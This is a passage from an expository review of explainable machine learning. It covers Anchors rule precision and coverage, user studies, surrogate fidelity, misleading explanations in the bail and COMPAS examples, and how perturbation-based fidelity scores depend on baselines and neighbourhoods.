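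Readers also need to check how each paper defines "precision". In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, Takemura and Inoue (2024) build candidate rules from the branches of a model's decision trees. When they select among these rules, they calculate precision against the true labels, so a rule can score lower for correctly describing the model's mistakes.

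The search can also be slow. The 2018 paper reports times between a few seconds and a few minutes per explanation, but Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, say that explaining a single input can take several hours in some settings. At that speed, a lender who must give every rejected applicant a reason might leave some without one. Yu and colleagues store half-finished rules and adapt them to similar inputs, which made explaining the language model Llama 3 (8B) 8.74 times faster.

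### Do people know when a rule applies?

Ribeiro and colleagues compared Anchors with LIME by asking 26 students, who were taking or had taken a machine learning course, to predict the outputs of two models. One model predicted income and the other predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested. Each student used Anchors for one model and LIME for the other. For each model, students looked through ten predictions and then guessed the output on ten new cases, ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second. In a further task, students predicted a model's answers to 20 questions about two images, before and after seeing explanations.

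Students were told to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Perceived coverage is the share of cases in which they made a prediction, and precision is the share of those predictions that were right. The last two columns below come from multiplying the two averages, so they are approximate.

| Task | Explanation | Perceived coverage | Precision | Right per 100 cases | Wrong per 100 cases |
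|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | none | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44 | 36 |
| | one from LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61 | 28 |
| | one from Anchors | 43.1% | 100% | 43 | 0 |
| Rearrest | none | 63.5% | 83.1% | 53 | 11 |
| | one from LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54 | 1 |
| | one from Anchors | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24 | 1 |
| First image | none | 39.8% | 61.5% | 24 | 15 |
| | LIME | 71.5% | 57.5% | 41 | 30 |
| | Anchors | 31.9% | 93.0% | 30 | 2 |
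| Second image | none | 30.8% | 68.4% | 21 | 10 |
| | LIME | 54.2% | 76.3% | 41 | 13 |
| | Anchors | 27.3% | 98.9% | 27 | 0 |

The results for the first image show most clearly how an explanation can mislead users about where it applies. With LIME, students thought they could predict the model's output nearly twice as often as before, but their precision fell slightly. With Anchors, they made predictions less often and were nearly always right.

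Students shown Anchors explanations avoided errors largely by declining to answer, so they also got fewer cases right. On the income task, students shown LIME explanations got about 18 more cases per hundred right and 28 more wrong, so Anchors is better unless wrong predictions do very little harm. On the rearrest task, LIME students got about 30 more cases right with hardly any extra errors, so one LIME explanation was clearly more useful.

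That advantage disappeared after the second explanation, when precision on rearrest fell to 72.9% with LIME and stayed at 95.8% with Anchors. On income, the two methods were close, at 89.9% with LIME and 87.4% with Anchors. Swings this large are unsurprising with roughly 13 students per method on each model. The students were faster with Anchors, taking 13 seconds per prediction on income against 28.5 with LIME, and 21 of the 26 preferred it. The study is decent evidence that a visible condition helps people with some training know when to abstain. It did not test whether they made better decisions as a result.

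### Precise rules that apply to almost nobody

High precision is easy to achieve if coverage doesn't matter. In the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues measured how much of the test data an average Anchors rule applied to.

| Data | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 28.6% | 28.4% | 16.6% |
| Income | 10.7% | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| Rearrest | 6.8% | 4.8% | 1.1% |

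Logistic regression, the simplest of the three models, adds up weighted features. Its rules covered the most cases on every dataset. Rules for the neural network covered the fewest. On the rearrest dataset, the average rule for the network applied to about one person in ninety, with a precision of 93.4%. A user who had read one such rule would know almost nothing about the network's predictions for other people.

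The rule format does not explain all of this. The researchers simulated a user who applied a LIME explanation only above a confidence threshold, which they tuned on the test data to match the precision of Anchors. Even with this tuning, which no real user could do, a LIME explanation of the rearrest network covered just 1.5% of cases. Short explanations of this network seem to be either narrow or unreliable.

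The narrowest rules are for inputs near the model's decision boundary, where almost any change flips the output. The model gave one man in the income data a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000, and his rule needed nine conditions, including his age band, race, marital status and occupation. For an applicant whom a lender only just rejected, such a rule would do little more than repeat the details on her application, although she may have more reason than most to ask what would have changed the result. The researchers concede that LIME may be preferable in these cases, provided users don't generalise from its explanations.

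Showing several rules increases coverage. For boosted trees predicting rearrest, a single rule covered 4.8% of the data on average, while ten rules chosen to maximise their combined coverage covered about half. But this selection favours broad rules, so it describes the model's common behaviour first and may never cover the unusual cases an auditor is looking for. Two rules can also apply to the same person and imply different outputs. The paper calls this unlikely and suggests alerting the user if it happens.

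### A wide rule that fails in one place

Suppose 20,000 people apply for loans, and a rule describes the model as approving anyone with no late payments and debts below 40% of income. 10,000 applicants meet the rule's conditions, so its coverage is 50%. The model approves 9,500 of them, so the rule's precision is 95%.

All 500 exceptions are people who moved house in the last three months, and the model denies every recent mover the rule covers. The rule's precision is therefore zero for recent movers and 100% for everyone else it covers. A recent mover who relies on the rule when applying for a loan will be denied, although the overall precision of 95% implies a one-in-twenty risk of denial. Overall precision would still be 95% if the 500 exceptions were scattered at random.

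Adding the condition "has not moved in the last three months" would raise precision to 100% and lower coverage only from 50% to 47.5%. But if the lender had set the precision threshold at 90%, the Anchors search would not choose this better rule. Both rules would meet the threshold, and among rules that do, the search picks the one with the highest coverage, regardless of any extra precision.

A stricter threshold would exclude the bad rule, but it would also make the rules narrower everywhere else. Examining the exceptions is easier. A check of 200 covered applications would find about ten exceptions, and anyone who compared those ten forms would probably notice that the applicants had recently moved. Someone who only counted the exceptions would report 95% fidelity and miss the pattern. If the exceptions shared an ethnicity or an age band instead, the same average would hide a difference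 in fidelity between groups.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable and reporting where local and global explanations disagree. It defines coverage as the share of test cases in which the local fit is acceptable. Under this definition, a region where the explanation fails lowers coverage, whereas an average over everyone the explanation is meant to describe could hide the failure.

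### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

Narrow rules and wide rules with holes both result from a trade-off between coverage, accuracy and simplicity, which *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes for surrogates. A simple surrogate makes errors when it has to imitate a complicated model everywhere. A surrogate that only has to imitate the model near one input can be more accurate at the same complexity, or simpler at the same accuracy, but it describes less of the model. At the extreme, a surrogate for a tiny region can be both simple and exact but of very little use.

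The region's size can also change the explanation. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They chose one input, drew circles of different radii around it and fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs inside each circle. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the widest circle and negative in the smaller ones. If a lender used such explanations, a long credit history could appear to count for or against an applicant depending on a radius she never sees. The conflicting explanations may both be correct, because each summarises a different region.

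Accuracy rose as the circles shrank, then levelled off along with the coefficients. The researchers therefore propose fitting surrogates over a range of radii and showing users where the answer changes. They also fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a fresh sample of points, to see how much the coefficients varied by chance. These were toy experiments in two dimensions, and the researchers acknowledge that a radius is a generic way to define coverage. A wide circle may contain few or no real applicants.

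Which of the three quantities to fix depends on the user. A loan officer who wants to predict the model's decisions by hand needs a rule that is short and reliable and, within those limits, covers as many cases as possible. This is nearly the problem Anchors solves. An auditor who has to sign off a model for all applicants can't give up coverage, so she has to accept a longer explanation or a less faithful one. A rejected applicant needs an explanation that is right about her own case and short enough to read, and she may not care whether it applies to anybody else.

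Each of these cases has a constraint, a minimum that the explanation must meet however well it does on other measures. Many methods use a penalty instead. *Context-Adaptive Inference* gives the general form, in which the designer picks the surrogate that minimises a fidelity term plus $\lambda$ times a complexity term over a chosen set of inputs. $\lambda$ sets how much fidelity the designer will give up for a simpler explanation. A penalty seems reasonable for a developer exploring a model, but it suits the rejected applicant badly, since the method could give her a false reason because it was shorter.

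### Generalising from one attribution

Attributions don't come with a condition for when they apply, so readers make up their own. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) offers a way to check the generalisations that result. Its main example is a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, with SHAP attributions for each word. In one positive review, "memorable" gets 0.48 and "for" gets −0.02. A reader might conclude from these scores that the model relies on strongly positive words and ignores filler words.

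ExSum turns a conclusion like this into a rule that specifies which words it applies to and the range in which their attributions should fall. Three measures describe the rule.

- Coverage is the share of all words that the rule applies to.
- Validity is the share of those words whose attribution falls in the predicted range.
- Sharpness is the chance that the attribution of a word picked at random from all the text falls outside the range. A rule with a very wide range is nearly always valid, but it has low sharpness because it predicts so little.

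Stated as a rule, the "memorable" generalisation is that words at least as positive as "memorable" have attributions of 0.48 or more. The rule covers 1.6% of words, with a sharpness of 99.8% and a validity of 3.1%, so the conclusion that looked natural after one review is wrong about 97% of the time. Raising validity to 90.4% requires starting the range at −0.01, which lowers sharpness to 28.6%. The reader can then conclude only that strongly positive words seldom count against a positive verdict. The belief about filler words was also often wrong, since only 64% of them had attributions within 0.05 of zero.

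Reading more explanations helped only partly. The researchers simulated several ways of generalising from 1, 10 or 30 reviews. After ten reviews, only one combination of method and word type exceeded 80% validity. Writing a separate rule for each word worked better, but after 30 reviews it produced more than 500 rules, too many for anyone to use.

Zhou and colleagues then spent about three hours building a set of nine rules that covered every word. On new reviews, its validity was 89.4% and its sharpness 26.2%. A random word's attribution would fit the predicted ranges about 74% of the time, so the rules improved on chance by only about 15 percentage points. The researchers call this a crude understanding. ExSum also does not test whether the attributions are correct, so a rule could describe SHAP's numbers perfectly even if those numbers misrepresented the model.

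### Reading too much into a correct explanation

People can also go wrong about the kind of information they have received. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this on 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw four explanations of models that predicted a person's risk of chronic disease:

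- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction changed as two features varied
- a counterfactual, which gives a small change to the inputs that would reverse the prediction
- the model itself, either a decision tree or a logistic regression

Both models were simple enough for the researchers to ensure that every explanation was exactly right, so low fidelity can't account for any misunderstanding. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart shows that body mass index affects the predicted risk, but not whether a higher index raises or lowers it.

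On the statements that the explanation settled, 85% of participants were right with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. They did much worse on the open statements, where the best result was 39%, with the counterfactual. Guessing among the three options would give 33%. Participants answered "cannot infer" fewer than two times out of eight on average, although it was the right answer to four.

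Confidence was little help in spotting the errors. With the bar chart and the model itself, people who wrongly thought they could judge the open statement were significantly more confident than those who saw that they couldn't. People who did well on the settled statements were not significantly better on the open ones.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more it misleads, but their data support this only in part. The counterfactual was harder to understand than the map or the bar chart and misled fewer people. But the model itself was the hardest to understand, and in their regression its readers did not do significantly better on the open statements than readers of the map or the bar chart. Each explanation also had its own statements, which may account for some of the differences. There is stronger support for the broader result that, with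 all four types, people were better at using what an explanation contained than at noticing what it left out.

The researchers doubt that a list of limitations would solve the problem, because no list could include everything an explanation omits. They suggest pairing explanations, for instance by putting a bar chart of feature importance beside a counterfactual so that readers don't assume the two features in the counterfactual are the most important ones. They did not test this, and the bar chart would itself mislead readers about direction.

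## High fidelity with the wrong reasons

Participants in Xuan and colleagues' experiment misread explanations that were exactly right about the model, and closer reading might have helped them. Closer reading can't help a user when the explanation matches the model's outputs but gives reasons other than the model's, because neither the explanation nor its fidelity score shows the difference.

### A fidelity of 100% with the wrong feature

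Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model perfectly and still mislead. Their example has two input features. The first, $x_1$, follows a standard normal distribution, and the second, $x_2$, always equals it. The model uses one feature and the explanation uses the other:

$$B(x_1,x_2) = \mathbf{1}[x_2 \geq 0], \qquad E(x_1,x_2) = \mathbf{1}[x_1 \geq 0]$$

Each function outputs 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Users want the model to rely on $x_1$ and would object if it used $x_2$. Since the two features are equal for every input that occurs, $E$ and $B$ always agree, so $L(E,B) = 0$ and fidelity is 100%. A user who reads $E$ sees only $x_1$, the feature she approves of.

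The functions $E$ and $B$ disagree whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ have opposite signs, but such inputs have probability zero, so they don't affect the score. More test data from the same population wouldn't reveal the difference. Rudin's claim that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model therefore doesn't hold for fidelity as researchers measure it.

While the correlation holds, it makes no difference to anybody's decision which of the two features the model uses. It matters when somebody acts on the explanation, because an applicant who improves $x_1$ without changing $x_2$ will get the same output as before. It also matters if the population changes or if the law forbids using $x_2$.

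Perfect correlation is rare in real data. By a standard result, two normal features with correlation $\rho$ differ in sign with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. The explanation in the proof would therefore have a fidelity of 95.5% with a correlation of 0.99, and 85.6% with a correlation of 0.9. So if one feature decides every case, a single stand-in must correlate very strongly with it for the explanation to have high fidelity. But a prohibited feature usually decides only some cases. If race decides the output for 10% of defendants, and a stand-in gives the wrong output for a fifth of them, the explanation loses only two percentage points of fidelity.

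Lakkaraju and Bastani's second theorem covers imperfect stand-ins. Call an explanation or model acceptable if it includes the features that users want and omits the ones they object to. Let $e$ be the error of the best explanation of any kind, and let $r$ be the share of cases in which the best acceptable model disagrees with the real one. Finally, let $a$ be the extra error from using only acceptable explanations to describe that acceptable model. Then some acceptable explanation of the real model has an error of at most

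$$e + 2r + a$$

The proof uses the fact that the rate at which two functions disagree is at most the sum of the rates at which each disagrees with a third. If $e$ is 1%, $r$ is 2% and $a$ is 0.5%, an explanation that hides the prohibited features can reach a fidelity of at least 94.5%.

Both theorems describe an explanation as "potentially" misleading because they assume that people judge a model by which features the explanation mentions, provided the explanation's fidelity is high enough. The researchers tested that assumption with law students.

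### The bail study

The study used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Each record had 37 features and was labeled "risky" if the defendant fled or committed a new crime. The researchers first asked 47 law students which features a model should use and which it should leave out. All were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and 16 reported in-depth knowledge. The students objected most to race and gender, and the features they wanted most were prior jail terms and prior failures to appear in court.

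The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. It was right about 83.28% of defendants in the test data. They also produced three explanations, using an algorithm that searches for high-fidelity if-then rules while including or excluding chosen features. The model was itself a short set of rules, so they could show it to some students and ask what they thought of it once they knew how it worked.

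Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the trust test. Each saw either the model or one explanation, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Prior jail terms and failures to appear | Fidelity | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | omitted | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
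| Explanation with none of the four | omitted | omitted | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | omitted | included | 98.2% | 88% |

The three explanations differ in fidelity by less than two points, but the share of students who trusted the model ranged from one in ten to nearly nine in ten. The reasons students gave for their answers were mostly about whether the explanation mentioned race and gender. The researchers had warned all the students that the explanations were correlational and not causal, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender still trusted the model. The warning may have helped a little, but the study had no group without it for comparison.

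With about ten people in each group, the exact percentages, which fit counts of 1 of 11, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and roughly 8 of 9, mean little. On those counts, a 95% confidence interval for the last group runs from about 52% to nearly 100%, and the gap between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The paper's headline claim that the best-liked explanation made people 9.8 times as likely to trust the model depends on the single student in the comparison group who trusted it. One more would have halved the ratio. The main contrast is much firmer, since on the same counts 2 of 21 students trusted the model when race and gender were visible, against 15 of 19 when they were not.

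The setting probably enlarged the effect. The same students had earlier listed the features they objected to, which may have primed them to look for race and gender. The question also described the explanation as the product of "state-of-the-art ML", and their answers had no consequences. A judge or a procurement officer might ask for error rates or a trial period before trusting a model.

The researchers also chose the explanations to mislead, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary explanations mislead. A developer who considered only fidelity would have picked the least misleading of the three, which had the highest fidelity. But it beat the most misleading one by only 0.7 points, or about 56 cases in a test set of 8,000. A developer who slightly preferred shorter rules, or rules that a client would like, could pick the most misleading one without intending to deceive anyone.

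### COMPAS and the explanation that named race

In the bail study, the model used race but two explanations omitted it. Rudin describes the opposite mistake in a 2016 report by the news organisation ProPublica, which said that the proprietary rearrest score COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The evidence included a regression that predicted COMPAS scores from race and other features. Rudin regards this regression as an explanation model and objects that ProPublica inferred from it that COMPAS itself depends on race.

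ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports a regression on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, that predicted whether each got a low score or a higher one. It adjusted for age, gender, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person went on to reoffend. The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477. The published coefficients give a 17.9% chance of a higher score for a white man aged 25 to 45 with no priors, a felony charge and no later offence, and a 25.9% chance for a Black man of the same age group and record. ProPublica's statement that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score comes from this comparison.

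Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula. They plotted scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors. According to the official documentation, those points should form a straight line, but they formed a curve that was steepest among the young. They subtracted this curve from the scores and used four algorithms to predict the remainder, with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error by only about 0.01 with each algorithm, from 0.520 to 0.506 with boosted trees. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

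This test also relies on how closely fitted models match the outputs. Race may add little to a prediction because other features carry the same information, as $x_1$ does for $x_2$ in the proof. The researchers acknowledge that only the company could verify their hypothesis. They also had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use. Criminal history accounted for surprisingly little of the score, and one possible explanation they give is that COMPAS depends heavily on answers that reflect poverty, such as how hard a person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage.

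Their criticism of ProPublica's regression is also partly wrong. They write that it assumed a straight-line effect of age, but ProPublica's published table divides age into three bands. The bands are still wide enough that the middle one groups 26-year-olds with 44-year-olds. The reconstructed curve puts those ages about 0.7 points apart, on a scale where most scores fall within a few points of each other. Because race and age are correlated in these data, some of the effect that ProPublica attributed to race could still come from age.

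Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, also objected. Its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, Equivant, calls the regressions misspecified and denies that the data support a finding of racial bias. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by criminologists, concludes too that ProPublica failed to show bias.

ProPublica could have limited itself to a narrower claim than the one Rudin attacks. Its original story states that race is not one of the 137 questions behind the scores. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* explains that the reporters were looking for a relationship between race and high scores after controlling for other variables. A regression can support that claim about outputs without revealing the formula. The original story went further when it described a test that "isolated the effect of race", which readers could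 easily take to mean that COMPAS uses race.

ProPublica's best-known finding comes from simple counts, not from the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Rudin and colleagues reply that these rates don't adjust for age or criminal history, and that a model using only age would look just as unfair by this measure. The two sides disagree about what counts as fair, and no explanation of COMPAS would settle that.

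*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) brought part of the argument about the formula closer to a resolution. Northpointe had answered that the equation in its guide was an informal description, and that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. The researchers take this to mean that the score may indeed depend nonlinearly on age. They also credit ProPublica with publishing its data and code, without which they couldn't have found the flaws in its analysis.

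Rudin suggests calling fitted models of this kind "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The new name would have made the COMPAS dispute clearer, since ProPublica's regression could be an accurate summary of who gets high scores even if the formula never uses race. It would have helped less in the bail study, where all three explanations were accurate summaries and the students had already heard that they were only correlational.

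### A correct explanation of a model that uses the wrong evidence

An explanation can also correctly report a model's bad reasons. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, studied this with image classifiers. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to recognise the garment. They also added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole image. In the strongest setting, the shortcut matched the right answer in 95% of training images, so a network could do well using the shortcut alone.

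The researchers then tried to correct the networks with explanation-guided learning, which uses regions that people have marked as relevant during training. Some versions penalise a network when its attributions fall outside the garment. Another version, called Sufficiency, also trains the network on images that contain only the garment. The researchers measured four things:

- robustness: accuracy when the shortcut no longer matches the answer
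- reliance: accuracy on the garment alone compared with accuracy on the shortcut alone
- plausibility: how much of the attribution falls on the garment
- fidelity: whether changing the pixels that an attribution ranks highest alters the prediction sooner than changing those it ranks lowest

Their fidelity score is a perturbation test, so it comes closer to faithfulness than the agreement between outputs in the bail study does.

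The four measures often diverged. Penalising attributions outside the garment raised plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but robustness by at most 1.6. Training on garment-only images raised robustness by up to 4.8 points, but improved plausibility less than the penalty did. A developer who judged the two methods by their heatmaps would have chosen the penalty, which changed the network's behaviour less.

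When backgrounds matched the answer 95% of the time, training with Sufficiency made a standard image network (ResNet18) more robust and more reliant on the garment, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. When the coloured square matched the answer equally often, a combination of training methods improved robustness, reliance and plausibility, but fidelity fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had moved the explanations towards the garment further than it had moved the network. The lower scores are consistent with that but don't prove it.

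Before the correction, an explanation could score well by highlighting the square, because the network was using the square. An auditor needs that explanation, but someone who saw only its fidelity score might take it as a sign that the network was sound. The researchers therefore warn that higher fidelity does not show that a model relies on the intended evidence.

An attribution can highlight the right region and still leave out most of the reason for a prediction. Rudin shows two heatmaps of the same image, one for the label Siberian husky and one for transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. The heatmaps show which part of the image the network uses, but not what about that part supports the label.

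These experiments are controlled but artificial. A garment with a coloured square in the corner is much simpler than a scan in which hospital, equipment and disease are all correlated. The main results also use the training settings that gave the highest accuracy with randomised shortcuts, so the gains in robustness are probably somewhat overstated. Neither problem affects the finding that fidelity can fall while the other measures improve, because a few clear cases are enough to establish it.

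### Breaking the correlation

Some researchers require fidelity before they interpret a surrogate. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* interprets a surrogate only after checking that it reproduces the model's scores, and treats the results as a description of the part it reproduces. This excludes surrogates that don't match the model, but all three explanations in the bail study would have passed this check.

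A better test is to change one feature while holding the others fixed. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, both functions output 1 for the input (1, 1). Changing $x_2$ to −1 flips the model's output but not the explanation's, which shows that the model uses $x_2$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ varied independently in the test data, fidelity would drop from 100% to 50%. Lakkaraju and Bastani recommend causal explanations for this reason, but did not test whether such explanations would have changed the students' answers.

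*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is more pessimistic, and describes the gap between explanation and model as impossible to remove for any method that can only query the model's inputs and outputs. That seems too strong when the question is whether a given input affects the output, since the single query above answers it. But a dishonest provider can, as the survey also notes, connect the explanation method to a harmless substitute model, and the auditor's queries would then give accurate answers about the wrong model.

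Changing features one at a time has other limits even when the provider is honest. Suppose a lender denies anyone who has either a low credit-bureau score or several late payments, and an applicant has both. Correcting either entry alone leaves the decision unchanged, so the test suggests that neither matters. Testing pairs would catch this, but forty entries make 780 pairs, and some models combine more than two entries. The test can also create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of employment. The model's output for them may be a poor guide to how it treats real applicants.

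The test also doesn't detect proxies for race. If a model uses postcode as a substitute for race, changing the race entry doesn't change the output. The test can't be run on a model with no race entry, such as COMPAS. Northpointe could vary the answers about work or education and see how much each one changes the score, but a defendant or a journalist without the formula could not. Even then, someone would have to decide how strongly an answer must be linked to race before using it counts as using race.

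### Several views of one model

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested another remedy, a tool that produced different explanations of the bail model on request. The six students who had not taken part in the trust test used it to explore the model. They could ask, for example, how the model made predictions for defendants of different races. Only one of the six (16.7%) trusted the model, close to the 9.1% among students who saw the model itself.

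Six people are too few to establish that the tool works as well as showing the model, and the true share could plausibly be over half. The students had also told the researchers that race and gender should not count, so they knew what to look for. A user who does not think to ask about postcode or marital status will not get a view that includes that feature.

Asking about race can also lead to the COMPAS mistake. A view that splits defendants by race will show different outputs for any model whose inputs are correlated with race, even if race is not one of them. The bail students would have been right to conclude from such a view that their model used race, but they could have drawn the same conclusion about a model that did not. A difference between groups is a reason to test the model further by changing its inputs.

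A more systematic version is to examine every model that matches the outputs about equally well. Rudin and colleagues report that Fisher and co-authors did this for COMPAS, searching the close matches for those that depend most and least on race. These two extremes give a range of dependence on race. An auditor could learn something about the real formula from a narrow range, provided that the formula is among the kinds of model searched. If the range is wide, the outputs aren't enough to determine how much the formula depends on race, and somebody has to change the inputs or read the formula.

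## How fidelity is scored, and what the average hides

Changing inputs by hand to see what a model uses is slow, so researchers have automated it. Most methods for scoring feature attributions alter an input many times, run the model on each copy and check whether the output changes as the attribution implies. A surrogate's score is simply how often its labels match the model's, which is the fidelity score in the table of ten applications. Scores based on altered inputs depend on choices that the final number doesn't show.

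### Removing and restoring features

Shanklin and colleagues compare scores on a small invented model with four features. The table gives the model's probability for its predicted class when some features keep their values and the others take a neutral baseline value.

| Features that keep their values | Output |
|---|---|
| all four | 1.00 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.40 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 0.85 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 0.90 |
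| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 |
| one or none | 0 |

Suppose an attribution gives the four features 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Each number is exactly how far the output falls when that feature alone goes to its baseline. Write $s(x)$ for the model's output on the original input and $R$ for the top-ranked features, here 1 and 2. Four common scores then work as follows:

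- Comprehensiveness is the fall in output when the top features go to their baselines, $s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$. Without features 1 and 2 the output is 0.30, so the score is 0.70. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the fall when only the top features keep their values, $s(x) - s(x^{R})$. Features 1 and 2 alone give 0.05, so the score is 0.95. Lower is better, despite the name.
- Deletion removes the features one at a time, starting from the top. The output goes from 1.00 to 0.40, 0.30, 0 and 0, and the average fall over these five points is 0.66. Higher is better.
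- Insertion starts with every feature at its baseline and restores them from the top. The output goes from 0 to 0, 0.05, 0.95 and 1.00, and the average is 0.40. Higher is better.

The same attribution scores fairly well on comprehensiveness but very poorly on sufficiency, because the model needs features 1 and 2 to produce its full output but produces little of it from those two alone.

Evaluators also have to decide how many features count as top features. DeYoung and co-authors, who proposed comprehensiveness and sufficiency for language models, average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of a text's tokens (words or parts of words).

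### Infidelity on a model with two features

The four scores above use only the ranking of the features. Yeh and co-authors proposed one in 2019, called infidelity, that also tests the sizes of the numbers. Let $\phi$ be the list of attributions and $I$ a change to the input, drawn from a distribution $\mu$ that the evaluator picks:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\right)^2\right]$$

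The term $\phi^\top I$ is the fall in output that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared gap between them, so a perfect score is 0.

A hypothetical lender uses a model with two yes-or-no features, late payments and high debt. The model gives a 0.1 probability of denial to an applicant with neither, 0.3 to one with late payments only, 0.2 to one with high debt only, and 0.8 to one with both. The applicant in this example has both.

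One way to explain her 0.8 is to remove each feature separately, which gives 0.6 for late payments and 0.5 for debt. A SHAP-style calculation instead averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can be removed, which gives 0.4 for late payments and 0.3 for debt.

| Change | Actual fall | Separate removal predicts | Squared error | SHAP-style predicts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
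| Remove late payments | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Remove high debt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Remove both | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.7 | 0 |

An evaluator who removes only one feature at a time gets an infidelity of 0 for separate removal and 0.04 for the SHAP-style numbers. One who makes all three changes equally often gets 0.053 and 0.027, so the ranking reverses even though neither evaluator has made a mistake.

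No attribution can score 0 on all three changes, because the two features' combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. The best possible pair of numbers, about 0.47 and 0.37, still has an infidelity of 0.018. If a model only added up the effects of its features, an attribution could score a perfect 0. So an infidelity of 0.02 can be close to the best possible for one model and poor for another.

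### Baselines and neighbourhoods

The baseline value can matter as much as the type of change. Suppose an applicant has no late payments, and the evaluator uses zero as the baseline for every entry. Removing her late-payment entry then changes nothing. In the infidelity formula, that feature's part of $I$ is always zero, so the attribution could give it any number without affecting the score. If the baseline were the average applicant instead, removing the entry would change its value, and the number the attribution gives it would affect the score.

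US lenders, for example, must tell rejected credit applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by a Shapley calculation against an approved reference profile. Their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell the applicant where she fell short of qualifying. If she is compared with an excellent applicant, her largest deficit may be in something that many approved borrowers also lack.

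The evaluator must also decide how far the altered inputs may stray from the original. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) turn every input into a list of yes-or-no entries and set the width of the neighbourhood with a parameter, $\sigma$. Each entry keeps its value with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$, independently of the others. About half of the entries flip when $\sigma = 0$, a quarter when $\sigma = 1$ and a seventh when $\sigma = 1.75$.

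Narrowing the neighbourhood over this range made explanations of an income model score about three times better on a measure of how often the model treated matching cases differently. The model didn't change, and the explanations still used five features. Narrowing the neighbourhood gave no such improvement on COMPAS data, so a score at one width can't be converted into a score at another.

### Altered inputs that could not exist

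When altering an input makes the output fall, the altered feature may have mattered, or the model may be reacting erratically to something unlike its training data. That data may contain nothing like a photograph with a grey square in the middle or a review with a third of its words missing.

Tables of ordinary data have the same problem, and the settings used by Koriche and colleagues allow a rough estimate of its size. Their data on California house prices have eight numerical attributes. Each attribute is split into four bands, with a yes-or-no entry for each band, so a real house has exactly one "yes" per attribute. When about 27% of entries flip at random, an attribute still has exactly one "yes" only 40% of the time. Fewer than one altered copy in a thousand has exactly one "yes" for all eight attributes. The other copies describe houses whose age, for example, falls in two bands at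 once or in none.

The paper does not include this estimate, though the researchers list following the real data more closely as future work. A score from such copies mostly measures how well an explanation imitates the model on impossible houses. It may give some information about the model's formula, but it is of little use to a buyer asking about a real house.

Filling the altered entries from real records, as Anchors does, makes the copies more realistic, but a copy can still combine entries that no real person has together.

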